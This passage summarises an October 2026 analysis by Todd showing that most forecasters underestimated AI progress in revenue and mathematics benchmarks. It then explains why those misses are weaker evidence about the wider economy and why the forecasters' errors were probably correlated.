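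In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had underestimated the speed of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed it in July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would solve 32% of a hard set of mathematics problems by the end of the year, but it had solved 94% by September.

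These misses are a reason to distrust forecasts of slow growth in AI test scores and revenue. They are weaker evidence about the wider economy, because someone could have predicted both perfectly and still been wrong about how soon farms, hospitals and building sites would change. The predictions also cover a single 18-month boom, so many of the forecasters probably made the same mistake, and treating their errors as independent overstates the evidence.
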